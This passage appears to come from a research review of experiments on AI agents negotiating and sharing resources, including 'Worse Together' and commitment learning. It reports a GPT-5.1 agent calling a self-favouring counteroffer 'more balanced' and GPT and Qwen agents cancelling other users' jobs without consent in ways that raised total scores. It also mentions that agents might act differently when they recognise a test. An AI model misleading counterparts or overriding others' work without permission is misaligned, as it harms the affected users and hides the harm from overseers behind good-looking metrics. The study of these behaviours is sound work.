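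An agent was especially vulnerable when the other agent knew its limit and could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When a GPT-5.1 seller could make the only offer and knew exactly how much the buyer would pay, it took 97.3% of the gains. When it knew only that a deal was possible, it took 68.8%. When the seller knew the buyer's exact limit but the negotiation allowed six messages, its share fell to 74.5%, so being able to reply gave the buyer some protection.

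Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models with each other. When the range of acceptable prices was narrow, all six pairings did better with exact information. When the range was wide, the three pairings that included GPT-5.1 did worse with it, by 13 to 28 percentage points on a score that rewards both agreement and an even split. Exact information therefore seems most useful when an acceptable deal is hard to find. This fits the earlier point that rough measurements may be good enough when a fight would be damaging.

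When the agents had ten resources to trade instead of two, exact information also improved the results of nine models and made almost no difference to the tenth. The agents did almost as well as possible when a mediator received the exact values and, from the trades both agents would accept, proposed the one with the largest total gain. This supports disclosing information only for an agreed use. But the researchers supplied the values, so the agents had no chance to exaggerate them to the mediator.

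Agents with exact information could also catch each other's misleading claims. In one trade, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" even though it raised GPT-5.1's share of the gains from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected, and they reached a more even deal.

### Learning to make commitments

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* studies agents that learn by trial and error and are not language models. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees what the others proposed, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment enforces their proposals. Otherwise, each agent can choose any action.

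In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when they hadn't all committed. If another agent always proposed that it defect while they cooperate, they rejected the plan and defected too.

In another game, no single-round deal could benefit both players. One player could give up 1 so that the other gained 2, but if neither did this, both got 0. The agents learned to commit several rounds ahead and take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round. In a third game, two agents on a grid learned to move in directions that helped each other. In a fourth, groups of up to ten agreed to contribute to a shared fund. For the larger groups, the training penalised proposals that would leave anyone worse off than with no agreement.

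These agents avoid a commitment race because no commitment binds until everyone has seen and accepted the whole plan, so an agent gains nothing by committing first. However, the environment enforces every promise and gives the agents no way to bind themselves outside the procedure. Unlike two strangers, they also practise together on the same game. In the earlier concert game, agents that had trained separately often failed to coordinate.

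### Separate agents or a shared one

Two people could also give their instructions to the same agent instead of having their agents negotiate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each. The separate agents could send each other messages. Groups of users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking. The paper tested up to five models in each setting, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The table shows how close the groups came to the best possible result or, for the clinic, how often they both booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient who had to move.

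| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic, patient's details in one call | 71% | 83% | 85% | 89% |
| Clinic, details spread over several calls | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as having only a side dish. The shared agent respected it about twice as often as the separate agents, which often finalised the order too early. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent could see it only 47–67% of the time when it finalised the order.

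Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which the separate agents had failed. When the software blocked an agent from checking out until it had read its messages, Opus 5 respected the request in 73% of reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without this change. Like the delay in the Boomerang protocol, the block gave agents a chance to learn something important before they committed themselves.

As the number of users sharing a computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher total score, so anyone who looked only at the total could mistake the interference for good coordination.

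When the researchers added a leader and told it to put the most valuable jobs first, separate agents outperformed the shared agent in the groups of four and eight that shared a computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents from about 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%.

The shared agent resembles the successor that two rivals might build in a merger. But the researchers decided what each job was worth, so nobody had to bargain over whose goals would count for more, and the users had no reason to fear each other. The experiment therefore gives some idea of what a group can gain from a single decision-maker, but not of whether two rivals could agree to create one.

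### Would more powerful agents do better?

More capable models often get better deals for their owners. Zhu, Sun and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that larger versions generally did better as both buyers and sellers. However, two strong agents won't necessarily reach more deals. Claude Opus 5.5 lost far more than the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 when it had exact information in an auction. This fits the earlier argument that bargaining can fail because of the agents' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

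The experiments are much weaker evidence of how powerful agents would behave if they could fight. When negotiations failed, the agents usually got nothing or a fallback that the researchers had chosen, and neither agent could build a weapon to make the other's fallback worse. An agent also couldn't accept a deal and later use its greater strength to break it. The agents that cancelled other users' jobs came closest to using force, but only a few hours of computing were at stake.

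The researchers also gave most agents their payoffs as numbers. Outside an experiment, two agents who had never met would have to work out what the other wanted, and might not know exactly what their own principals wanted. An agent that recognised it was in an experiment might also behave differently than it would with real stakes.

Researchers could test this more directly by having language models play the earlier game, in which B can't prove its strength without exposing its weak point. They could compare how the models play when B must disclose unconditionally and when A can first bind itself not to attack. They could also make a fight more damaging to see whether the models become more careful, and let B propose its own conditions instead of choosing from a list.
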